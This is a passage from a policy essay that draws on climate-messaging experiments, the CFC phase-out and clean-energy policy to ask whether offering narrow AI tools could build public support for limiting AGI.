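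An advertisement that warns about AGI and explains tool AI could still get fewer sign-ups than one that only warns, even if no reader becomes less supportive of restraint. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a balanced statement about AI likewise made people less willing to sign a petition.

### Why the results differ

The effect depends largely on how optimistic the wording is. Support fell when Raimi and colleagues told people that little more would be needed, but not when researchers described geoengineering as uncertain and risky. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), Gernot Wagner said that exaggerated messages can produce moral hazard or its opposite, while "sensible descriptions" produce neither.

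Another reason is that solar geoengineering sounds frightening. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans who received information about it were more likely to support a national carbon tax. In an earlier German experiment with about 650 people, Merk and two colleagues found that similar information made people more willing to pay to offset their emissions. Someone who learns that scientists are thinking of spraying acid into the sky may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, or want to make sure that nobody has to do it.

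The increase that Cherry and colleagues found is less certain than it looks. It was concentrated among people with egalitarian and communitarian views, whereas Antoan and colleagues found hints of an increase among people who were less worried about the climate. Antoan and colleagues also point out that the main analysis adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the information. If the information changed those answers too, the adjustment can distort the comparison between the groups.

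These experiments are a doubtful guide to tool AI because readers may find solar geoengineering itself frightening, while AI that finds new antibiotics sounds like good news. Carbon removal is a closer match because it is less alarming, and the worst result there was the lower sense of threat that Wolske and her colleagues found in 2017. An offer of AI tools could be more reassuring than either technology, especially if the speaker calls the tools safe and controllable.

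The samples differ as well. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's study, 57 per cent of participants were liberal and only 24 per cent conservative, while the 2017 carbon-removal experiment found the strongest indirect fall in support among conservatives. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's participants also supported the carbon tax quite strongly to begin with, so there was little room for an increase. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo attribute some of the disagreement to methods. None of the five earlier studies they reviewed combined a hidden purpose, a control text about climate change and a measure of actual behaviour.

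The speaker's identity may matter more than the argument. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,000 American voters read about solar geoengineering as a complement to cutting emissions, a replacement for it or a moral hazard. Whether the information came from the voter's own party affected support for the technology much more than any of these descriptions did. In a survey of 1,488 adults, *Removing carbon, governing deployment* (Scott-Buechler, 2026) found that endorsements from environmental groups increased approval of carbon-removal policy, while endorsements from fossil fuel companies reduced it. Both results concern support for the technologies themselves, so they do not show whether a trusted speaker could offer a fix without weakening support for cutting emissions.

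Most of Scott-Buechler's respondents saw carbon removal as a complement to other climate policy, and expected laws promoting it to reduce fossil fuel use. Hearing about carbon removal gives people with these views little reason to turn against emissions cuts. If voters assumed that governments would both fund AI tools and limit AGI, hearing about the tools would be less likely to weaken their support for the limits, but nobody seems to have asked voters whether they assume this.

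No meta-analysis appears to have combined the results of these experiments. The closest is a review by Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, of 75 papers on carbon removal published between June 2023 and December 2025. They call the evidence on moral hazard mixed, but they were studying what shapes attitudes to carbon removal, including the fear that it will delay emissions cuts. They also warn that opinions may change easily because few people know much about the methods, and the same is probably true of opinions about tool AI.

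### A mild policy that drew people away from a carbon tax

The largest losses of support come from experiments on a rival policy. Carnegie Mellon University describes research, published in 2019, on whether a green energy nudge weakens support for a carbon tax. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or charging them more. Under this one, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable plan unless they opted out. The tax would be $40 per ton of carbon.

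In the first three experiments, all participants read about a nudge and the tax and then imagined being a policymaker. Half of them, chosen at random, could pass the tax or do nothing. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

| Experiment | Backed the tax when it was the only option | Backed the tax when a nudge was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
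| Repeat, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax and green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax and pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

The two falls in the repeat experiment were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But the pooled effect across all the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, nearly four times what Harris found for meat substitutes. This is crowding out in the full sense, because participants could have had both policies and many still dropped the tax, whereas voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey had to choose between a ban and safety standards. The pension nudge had no such effect, so participants were not simply reluctant to pass two measures at once.

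Everyone in these three experiments had read about a nudge, including those who could pass only the tax, so it was having the nudge available as an alternative that reduced support. This may be why the effect is so much larger than in the geoengineering studies, where people only read about a technology that nobody could yet use on a large scale. If so, AI safety standards threaten support for a ban more than news of AI tools does, because a legislator can vote for standards right away and feel that the problem is being dealt with.

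Policymaking experience did little to prevent this effect. In a further experiment, 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, considered the two policies one after the other. In the climate version, 76 per cent backed the tax when they considered it first, compared with 59 per cent when they considered the nudge first.

The last experiment tested two ways of restoring support for the tax. Support was 70 per cent when people considered the tax before the nudge and 60 per cent when they considered it afterwards. It rose to 72 per cent when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and to 73 per cent when they explained instead that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge. Emily Ho, one of the researchers, concluded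 that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

The promise to lower other taxes is the treatment most like an offer of AI tools, because it makes the restriction cheaper without reducing the danger. The result shows that lowering a restriction's cost can cancel the appeal of an easier policy. But each group had only about 190 people. Everyone who heard about the tax cuts had also considered the nudge first, so the experiment cannot show whether the promise would raise support by itself.

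The repeat experiment in the table gives better evidence that cost matters. When the description stressed higher prices for transport, heating and other goods, support for the tax fell from 72 to 46 per cent even without a nudge. That 26-point fall is larger than any caused by the nudges. If fear of losing cures lowers support for restraint in the same way, a convincing substitute could recover a good deal of it. The comparison holds only for people who expect AGI to bring those cures, whereas everyone already pays for heating.

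### What this means for the wording of the offer

The optimistic text that reduced support for cutting emissions implied that the fix would deal with most of the danger. People offering AI tools should therefore present them as reducing what society would give up by limiting AGI, without implying that the tools make the limit unnecessary.

The message "Controllable AI is already curing diseases, so the future looks bright" invites that misunderstanding. A safer version would be: "AI tools can find many of these cures, so we can ban AGI and still get them. The tools will not stop anyone from building AGI, so we still need the ban." The second sentence serves the same purpose as the warning that the nudge would achieve little. It states what the tools cannot do without playing down the cures.

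A vague promise to pursue both a technical fix and restraint is probably not enough. Markusson et al., in *Beyond 'doing both'*, argue that people who call for both carbon removal and emissions cuts often don't say what that would involve, and recommend stating that removal can play only a relatively minor role. For AI, this would mean naming the limit on AGI and explaining what it would prevent. Antoan and colleagues' results give this some support. Reading about geoengineering together with the case for cutting emissions strengthened people's belief that cuts would work, while reading about geoengineering alone tended to weaken it.

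Careful wording may not help if the two policies come up for a vote separately. In another of the nudge experiments, 61 per cent backed the tax when they decided on it before hearing of the nudge, but only 43 per cent did when they decided on the nudge first, and 45 per cent when they decided on both together. Legislators who first vote to fund medical AI might likewise feel less urgency about limiting AGI. Advocates could try to put the funding and the limit into a single bill, so that nobody can vote for the tools alone. The nudge experiments did not test such a package, because people could always choose the nudge alone.

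## Did substitutes make the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals possible?

The experiments on meat and climate policy tested what people say about restrictions, whereas the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was a restriction that governments actually imposed. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, argues that the phase-out treaty set off much of the innovation, disputing a popular account that the phase-out succeeded because industry already had replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on the profits that DuPont, the largest producer, expected from replacements. The disagreement matters for AI because advocates of restraint need to know whether tools must deliver the benefits first or whether a believable prospect is enough.

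CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn or corrode metal, and they are barely toxic. Early refrigerators ran on gases that could poison people or catch fire, so refrigerators became much safer when manufacturers began using CFCs in 1928. Companies later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics, partly because they were cheap.

CFCs are also very stable, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There they break down and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

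### From spray cans to a worldwide phase-out

The dates below come mainly from Maxwell and Briscoe and from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

| Date | Event | State of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Cheap for sprays, none ready for most other uses |
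| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs as aerosol propellants | On sale for sprays |
| About 1980 | EPA proposes wider limits; DuPont soon stops funding research on substitutes | Candidates known, but too toxic or too expensive |
| 1985 | British scientists discover the ozone hole over Antarctica | Little work under way |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports worldwide limits | About five years away, given incentives |
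| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production by 1998 | Still in development for refrigeration |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs | At least five years away for key uses |
| 1990 | The London amendments require a full phase-out by 2000 | Patents rising quickly |
| 1991–92 | DuPont and the US government bring their end dates forward to about 1996 | Entering the market |

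Consumers turned against CFC sprays before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job, and Dugoua describes the switch as practically free.

Refrigeration had no such replacement. When EPA proposed extending the limits beyond aerosols in 1980, DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal, and it failed. The American government had thus banned CFCs in aerosols, which had cheap substitutes, and left most other uses alone. The simple model of support would predict this, since people who switched to a pump spray lost almost nothing.

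Other things also changed around 1980, though. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent over the following years, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. Public interest also faded once CFCs disappeared from spray cans. The easy substitute may therefore have helped the first ban and delayed the second, much as a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax in the Carnegie Mellon experiments.

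DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives around this time. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". No customer would pay more for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal, so DuPont had little reason to develop it.

The ozone hole revived the issue in 1985, because nobody had predicted so large a loss so soon. EPA also had a legal deadline. In *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview on the website of the environmental group NRDC, NRDC lawyer David Doniger recalls that the group sued EPA for failing to act on CFCs and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production. American companies then knew they might face limits that would not bind their foreign competitors.

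Doniger also describes how Donald Hodel, a member of Reagan's cabinet, favoured a "personal protection plan" in place of a treaty. NRDC told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and public opinion moved firmly against CFCs. Doniger was a participant and may overstate his side's part in that shift. But the episode suggests that an alternative policy people find absurd can strengthen support for a restriction.

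### Did DuPont expect to profit from a ban?

By the mid-1980s, DuPont was earning little from CFCs. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. These were harder to make, so only a few large chemical companies could compete, and DuPont had already done some of the research.

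As an invented example, say DuPont sells 100 units of CFCs at a price of 1 and earns 100. If a ban lets it sell only 40 units of a substitute, but at a price of 5, it earns 200. Higher production costs would take up part of the gain, but a company can sell much less and still make more money if customers have no cheaper choice. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that only governments could create such a market, by limiting CFCs everywhere.

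Buyers had little reason to oppose the higher price of substitutes. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a refrigerant that costs ten times as much adds $18, or less than 4 per cent. Manufacturers worried more about having to replace equipment before it wore out, and a gradual transition largely solved that problem.

This explanation has to account for why DuPont opposed a ban in 1980, when a ban would also have created a market for substitutes. One difference is that the 1980 proposal covered only the United States, whereas a treaty would also bind European companies. American producers had already lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. By 1986, DuPont's staff also believed that strict domestic regulation was coming unless industry acted first, so they were choosing between domestic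 and international limits.

The profit motive explains the direction of DuPont's policy better than its timing. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in March. Three weeks later, DuPont reversed its position. In between, an international panel of scientists had reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere. The expected profits can hardly have changed in three weeks, but the evidence and the chance of much stricter rules had.

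DuPont's managers said that science alone decided the company's exit from CFCs, and one told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made its commercial choice in 1986. Both accounts could be accurate, since managers who had already made that choice had no need to discuss it again. DuPont could also afford to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

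The profits were less secure than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an end date for the most widely used substitute, which still did some damage to ozone. But DuPont supported the treaty because of the profits it expected, so these later disappointments don't weaken the explanation.

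### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

To test the claim that substitutes were ready before 1987, Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate molecules. There were few before the treaty, and the number rose steeply afterwards. But chemists might have been publishing and patenting more in general in those years, so she needed to estimate how many there would have been without the treaty.

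She compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde. These have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone, so the treaty gave nobody a reason to study them. She chose 28 pollutants whose patent or article counts had followed a similar trend to the substitutes before 1987, then subtracted their later growth from that of the substitutes, a method called difference-in-differences. If patents on the average substitute rose by 23 a year and those on the average pollutant by 2, the estimated effect would be 21. She also adjusted for differences in the chemicals' uses, using software that sorts documents by their vocabulary.

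The manuscript that Dugoua (2023) completed three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the study gives two sets of estimates.

| Comparison | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute against 28 similar pollutants | Almost 400% | 576% |
| All substitutes together against a weighted mix of pollutants | 135% | 177% |

The first row represents about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute, compared with an average of 5.4 before the treaty. The second row uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants whose earlier record closely matches that of the substitutes. The estimates differ partly because nearly 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the first method counts these patents several times while the second counts them once. The lower figures are therefore safer, but even by those, patenting more than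 doubled.

The number of patents on substitutes climbed gradually after September 1987, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a ban made them valuable, they would have rushed to file patents before their competitors did, and the number should have jumped within months. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, probably did have a head start, since within weeks they filed a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily. But 87 per cent of the companies that filed patents on substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents.

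The estimates include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that put the treaty into effect, as well as the signing itself. They may also include the effect of the stronger scientific evidence of March 1988, because nothing similar happened with benzene. Dugoua found that patents rose just as sharply for substitutes that consumers never encounter, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely cause. But companies that sold only to factories could also have read the new evidence and expected stricter laws. Her results show that the whole effort to restrict CFCs produced a great deal of innovation, but they are weaker evidence of how much the 1987 text achieved alone.

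Her finding also helps explain how a modest treaty became a full ban. In standard economic models, countries sign large environmental agreements only when the cuts are cheap, which suggests that treaties achieve little. Dugoua adds the assumption that early cuts make later ones cheaper. Suppose the first half of a phase-out costs 10, the second half costs 50, and governments will pay up to 30 for each. They will agree only to the first half. But if companies' work to comply lowers the cost of the second half to 25, governments will agree to that too. A full ban would therefore have seemed unrealistic to anyone judging it by its cost in 1987.

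### The forecast of five years

DuPont's statement of September 1986 is a good test of both readings because it came a year before the treaty. DuPont said it had published findings in 1980 on several environmentally safe compounds that could replace CFCs in some but not all uses. It already made one of them, CFC-22, in large quantities. It said that "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had given companies a reason to develop the rest. With the right incentives, DuPont said, alternatives could reach the market in volume in roughly five years, the time it needed to test for toxicity, build new factories and change equipment.

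This contradicts the popular account that replacements were ready. It fits Dugoua's view that most of the development was still to come, and Maxwell and Briscoe's view that DuPont wanted a market that only regulation could create. It also shows that the treaty built on existing knowledge. Chemists already knew roughly which molecules to try, and had known some of them since the 1930s. Dialogue Earth describes a virtuous circle, beginning long before the treaty, in which progress on alternatives made policy easier.

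DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, so it had reason to emphasise the difficulties in its forecast. In 1988, 18 months after the forecast, its officials still put alternatives for the most important uses at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The forecast nevertheless proved fairly good, since world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty.

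DuPont's forecast helped its opponents, whatever the company intended. Maxwell and Briscoe write that once industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes in five years, the case for a phase-out became much stronger, and EPA and environmental groups pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years. Officials had more reason to believe the forecast from DuPont than from campaigners, because DuPont would have to make the substitutes and had spent a decade warning about the cost of losing CFCs.

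A substitute that was still far off satisfied the producer that expected to sell it, but companies that used CFCs wanted one that already worked. In August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that users knew of no alternative as efficient and durable as the existing compounds, and that one user hoped governments would not toughen the treaty. Makers of foam food containers, who could switch at once, had pledged in April to do so by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

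### Rivals, poorer countries and essential uses

Substitutes alone would not have made the treaty work, because any country that stayed out could have gone on making cheap CFCs. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contained them. It also threatened to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them. A country outside the treaty could sell refrigerators containing CFCs only to other outsiders, and that market shrank as countries joined. In the model of support, these measures lowered *c* by reducing the fear of losing out to a rival.

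Developing countries, by contrast, objected to paying for a problem that others had caused, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. Their consumption was growing fast enough to undermine the treaty if they refused to join. In London in 1990, the industrialised countries set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition and promised to make the technology easier to obtain. They rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont and its competitors kept control of their patents. Without the fund, many countries could not have afforded the substitutes.

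Governments also made exceptions where CFCs were hardest to replace. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* notes that the American ban of 1978 covered only nonessential aerosols. When the treaty's members later moved to a full phase-out, they exempted uses that were necessary for health or safety and had no feasible alternative, mainly asthma inhalers. Patients kept their medicine while companies developed inhalers with other propellants, so opponents could not say that the ban would leave patients without treatment. A limit on AGI could include a similar exemption for medical research, but it would be harder to keep narrow because, unlike an inhaler, an AGI built for medical research could be used for other purposes.

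### When the substitutes needed limits too

Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over the following decades. American manufacturers again supported the restriction, because they had developed the next generation of refrigerants and wanted to sell them.

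In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, and President Trump signed it. The law will reduce HFC production and imports to 15 per cent of their historic level by 2036, according to *AG Campbell Challenges Trump Administration Rule That Weakens Regulation* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) says the law won unusual bipartisan support because makers of alternatives had factories across the country. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, and few climate measures have won as many Republican votes.

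The second Trump administration then weakened part of the policy. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), a rule published in May, lets supermarkets install, until 2032, refrigeration systems whose gases cause up to 1,400 times as much warming as carbon dioxide. The earlier limit was 150 or 300 times, depending on the system. EPA argued that the old deadlines forced expensive technology on consumers and raised the price of food. It estimated the savings at about $56 million a year, or roughly 16 cents per American.

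Many of the companies that had invested in substitutes objected to the delay. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket equipment that cools with carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia to be ready for the original deadlines. John Hurst runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a manufacturers' association that DuPont helped to found under another name in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. He told Chemnick that the delay rewarded companies that had not invested and punished those that had.

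Three associations of distributors and contractors went to court over the rollback in June. One of them, PHCC (2026), said the rule would increase demand for HFCs while the law was reducing the supply. But McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reports that one refrigeration company sued because it thought the rollback was too small.

Companies that have invested in substitutes can thus become lasting supporters of a restriction, but they could not prevent the delay to the supermarket deadlines, even though it saved each consumer very little. EPA had set those deadlines itself, so a new administration could postpone them. The limits on total supply have survived so far because Congress wrote them into law, and EPA accepts in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that it must carry them out unless Congress changes the law.

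### Which of these conditions AI has

DuPont and the governments committed to limits when replacements for the most important uses were still only a believable prospect. This suggests that AI restraint could become possible before AI tools match the promised benefits of AGI. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Dugoua measured public opinion, however, so the case is better evidence about elites than about voters. The ozone hole, the threat of regulation and the interests of the companies that would sell the substitutes also contributed to the commitments.

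AI shares some of these conditions. A few companies lead frontier development, as a few led CFC production, so a few decisions could change the whole industry. Specialised tools might also substitute for AGI, and one of the leading companies, Google DeepMind, built one such tool, AlphaFold. But DuPont could give up CFCs, which were barely profitable and brought in 2 per cent of its revenue, whereas general models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI company would welcome a limit on AGI only if it expected to earn more from specialised tools under that limit than from AGI without it.

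AI companies also face a weaker threat of regulation than DuPont did. DuPont had already lost its aerosol business to a ban, and a legal settlement required EPA to decide what to do next. Most Americans say they want limits on AI, but few rank it among their most important issues, and no American regulator appears to have a similar duty to decide whether companies may build AGI. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, which scientists could measure. The gravest danger of AGI is still a forecast that experts dispute.

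CFC substitutes also had a simpler function. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold, and chemists could specify the properties it needed before they had a way to manufacture it. Nobody can write such a specification for an Alzheimer's cure, so no company can promise one in five years with the same confidence.

Dugoua's finding does give advocates an answer to the complaint that tools are not good enough yet. If a binding limit on AGI redirected money and talented researchers to tools, they might improve much faster than their record suggests, and many of the improvements might come from companies that do not work on them today. But this is an inference from chemicals to AI, and voters may not accept it from a campaign group. A leading AI company would come much closer to what DuPont did in 1986 if it said that it could deliver particular medical advances with narrow systems, provided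 its competitors faced the same limit.

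## Did cheaper clean energy build support for limits on fossil fuels?

DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements. Clean energy is a harder test, because the companies that make solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars often compete with the companies that a limit on fossil fuels would hurt. The substitutes are also much more developed than CFC replacements were in 1987. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, roughly a tenth of what it cost in 2010. Onshore wind cost slightly less, roughly a third of its 2010 cost. Electric car batteries cost a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. If good substitutes build support for restrictions, limits on fossil fuels should have become much easier to pass and to keep.

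### How subsidies are supposed to lead to limits

Most economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each ton of carbon dioxide. It is hard to pass because a few energy companies and heavy manufacturers would lose a lot, while everyone else would each gain only a little. In 2015, Jonas Meckling and colleagues at Berkeley proposed starting with subsidies and other support for clean industries. The new companies and their investors would then lobby for a carbon price because it would raise their competitors' costs. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* quotes their summary, "Carrots buy sticks". Political scientists call this approach policy sequencing.

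Their main evidence was that, of 54 governments that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013, nearly two-thirds had first required utilities to use renewable power or guaranteed a market for it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share may be just as high among governments without a carbon price. In that case, early support for renewables would not help predict which governments go on to price carbon. More than a third of the adopters also priced carbon without first taking either step.

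Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues set out the theory more fully in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017). They describe four barriers to strict climate policy: its cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will not follow. The tightest barrier determines how strict a policy can be. Suppose that voters would accept a carbon price of up to €20 a ton given its cost, but existing industries can block anything above €10. The price will then be €10. If subsidies create a clean industry strong enough to raise that limit to €40, the price can rise to €20. Cost is then the tightest barrier, and more lobbying by the clean industry will not raise the price further.

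Subsidies can lower that barrier too. Eric Biber, one of Pahle's co-authors, argues in Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* that subsidies have helped make solar, wind and batteries far cheaper, which makes larger emissions cuts politically feasible. He also warns that subsidies become expensive as an industry grows, and that early subsidies for electric cars mostly go to wealthier buyers. Governments eventually have to switch to other policies. Pahle and colleagues also warn that early policies may divert governments from stricter ones. The green energy nudge that reduced support for a carbon tax is an experimental example.

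To show that sequencing worked in a particular case, Pahle and colleagues would want evidence that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that a stricter policy passed as a result. They admit this is very hard to show. In *Starting low, reaching high*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle found such feedback from earlier policies to later ones in the EU's emissions trading and renewable energy policies. Compensation for reluctant participants and tools to control costs seem to have helped those policies become stricter, so cheaper technology may not have been enough by itself.

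### British coal

Coal supplied about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012. The last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024.

Gas was the first substitute for coal, and climate policy had little to do with its initial growth. After Britain privatised its electricity industry in 1990, companies built many gas plants because they were cheap and quick to build. In April 2013 the government introduced an extra charge on the carbon in power stations' fuel, and two years later it raised the charge to about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant roughly 0.4, so the charge added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. That £9 difference, together with cheap gas, was enough to shift generation from coal to gas, and coal's share of electricity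 fell from about 22 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2016.

In November 2015 ministers proposed closing the remaining coal plants by 2025, provided enough new gas plants could replace them. They later brought the date forward to October 2024. By then subsidised wind farms had also become a major source of power.

Britain had two limits, a carbon charge and a closing date for coal plants, and the substitutes affected them differently. The carbon charge was politically tolerable because existing gas plants could supply customers with the same electricity. The closing date came when coal was already disappearing, so it probably closed few plants that would otherwise have run for long. It may still have been useful as a commitment. When gas became very expensive in 2022, the government paid some coal units to stay on standby but kept the closing date.

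The weakness of coal's defenders also made a difference. Miners' unions had lost most of their power after the strike of 1984–85, and the last deep coal mine closed in 2015. Several companies that owned coal plants also owned gas plants or wind farms, so they could give up coal and stay in business. European pollution rules also forced some older plants to close. And Britain did not have to fear that China would capture its electricity market.

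This case fits the idea that a substitute makes a limit cheaper, but it is weak evidence that building the substitute first makes the limit possible. Wind supplied less than a tenth of Britain's electricity when the carbon charge took effect, so a large wind industry cannot have made the charge possible.

### Europe's 2035 limit on new combustion cars

In 2023 the European Union agreed to require new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which would effectively end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Electric cars made up about 15 per cent of new car sales in the EU that year. Unlike British ministers in 2015, European legislators set their limit while most buyers still chose petrol or diesel cars, and counted on electric cars to improve in time.

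They have since moved to soften it. In December 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested cutting new cars' emissions by 90 per cent instead of 100. *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* (Padeanu) reports that three party groups in the European Parliament agreed on 87.5 per cent in October 2026. *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that each petrol car emits as much as the average new car did in 2021 and that all other new cars are electric.

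| Version | Cut in new cars' emissions by 2035, compared with 2021 | Petrol cars it would leave room for |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2023 | 100% | None |
| Commission's proposal, December 2025 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| Parliament's committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | 1 in 8 |

The committee would also let carmakers offset a further 7.5 per cent with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU. Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*, reports that the committee's version is more favourable to carmakers than a compromise France and Germany reached on 15 October. The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026 (Durán, 2026, *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*) and must then negotiate with the member states. The 100 per cent target remains law until Parliament and the member states agree on a new one.

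Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) calls the vote a U-turn after heavy pressure from carmakers and governments. *Lessons from the combustion engine crash*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, lists weak consumer demand, Chinese competition and falling production among the causes. These causes are hard to separate, but they did not all work in the same way.

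Weak demand is a sign that electric cars were not yet good enough for many buyers. They usually cost more than similar petrol cars, and drivers without a charger at home or nearby find them less convenient. Price clearly affects demand. After Germany abruptly ended its subsidy for buyers in December 2023, its sales of electric cars fell by 27 per cent in a year. But the fall in sales cannot explain all of the political opposition, because Germany's government had already held up the 2035 law in March 2023 to demand an exception for cars that run on synthetic fuel.

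Chinese companies are among the strongest makers of electric cars, so better and cheaper substitutes also increased the threat to European carmakers. In the model of support, a cheap Chinese car can raise both *s*, the share of the benefit that drivers would keep, and *c*, the other costs of the limit, such as harm to workers in engine factories. *Invest in electric*, from the foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that rivalry with China is a reason to keep the target, because weakening it could leave the electric car market to China. Germany, Italy and six other member states nevertheless pressed for a softer rule.

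The limit was also unpopular with voters. University of Oxford's *Combustion engine ban least popular climate policy in Germany, France, Poland* (2024) describes a survey in which the ban was less popular than every other climate policy in all three countries, even among supporters of centre-left parties. Politicians could therefore gain from attacking it. The EPP Group, the centre-right alliance in the European Parliament, presented the committee's vote as fulfilling its pledge to reverse the ban.

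The retreat is only partial so far, since at 87.5 per cent, most new cars would still have to be electric. Electric cars may have made that much restriction acceptable, while carmakers cared more about the last eighth of the market than defenders of the ban did. Unlike the CFC exemption for asthma inhalers, this allowance would not be limited to people with no alternative.

Germany had a similar experience with home heating. About three-quarters of German homes used fossil-fuel heating when a draft law to phase it out leaked in February 2023. Heat pumps were available but could be expensive to install. The dispute centred on costs and on whether the government should decide how people heat their homes. The law passed that September after many revisions, and the government elected in 2025 has begun to weaken it.

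### American subsidies

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, contained large tax credits for clean power, electric cars and the factories that make them. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives, who according to the theory should have come to defend the law. In 2023, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues wrote in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* that the law could be the first step towards stricter American policies.

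The new industry won some support. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in favour of keeping energy tax credits. But nearly all of them voted for the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The law ended the credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars that September and set earlier end dates for the wind and solar credits. Credits for battery storage, nuclear power and carbon capture fared better.

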